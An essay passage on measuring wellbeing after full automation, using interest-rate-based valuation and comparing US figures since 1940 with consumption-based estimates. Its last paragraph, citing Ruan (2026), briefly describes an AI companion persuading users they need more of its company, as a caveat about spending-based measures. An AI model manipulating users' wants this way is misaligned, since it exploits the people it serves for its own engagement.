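To use invented figures, if value grew by 6 percent a year, the discount rate were 1 percent and the interest rate were 5 percent, wellbeing would grow by 2 percent a year.

By this method, lifetime wellbeing in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations based on consumption show it about doubling. But if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the rate on short-term government debt, the same method shows that wellbeing fell by more than half. Full automation could change interest rates by much more than that, so the measure might be hardest to use after full automation, when it would be most needed.

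Measures based on what people will pay also take their wants as given. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI systems can influence those wants while satisfying them. If an AI companion persuades its users that they need more of its company, their spending is weak evidence that they are better off. Health, lifespan and free time are easier to check without relying on what people buy.
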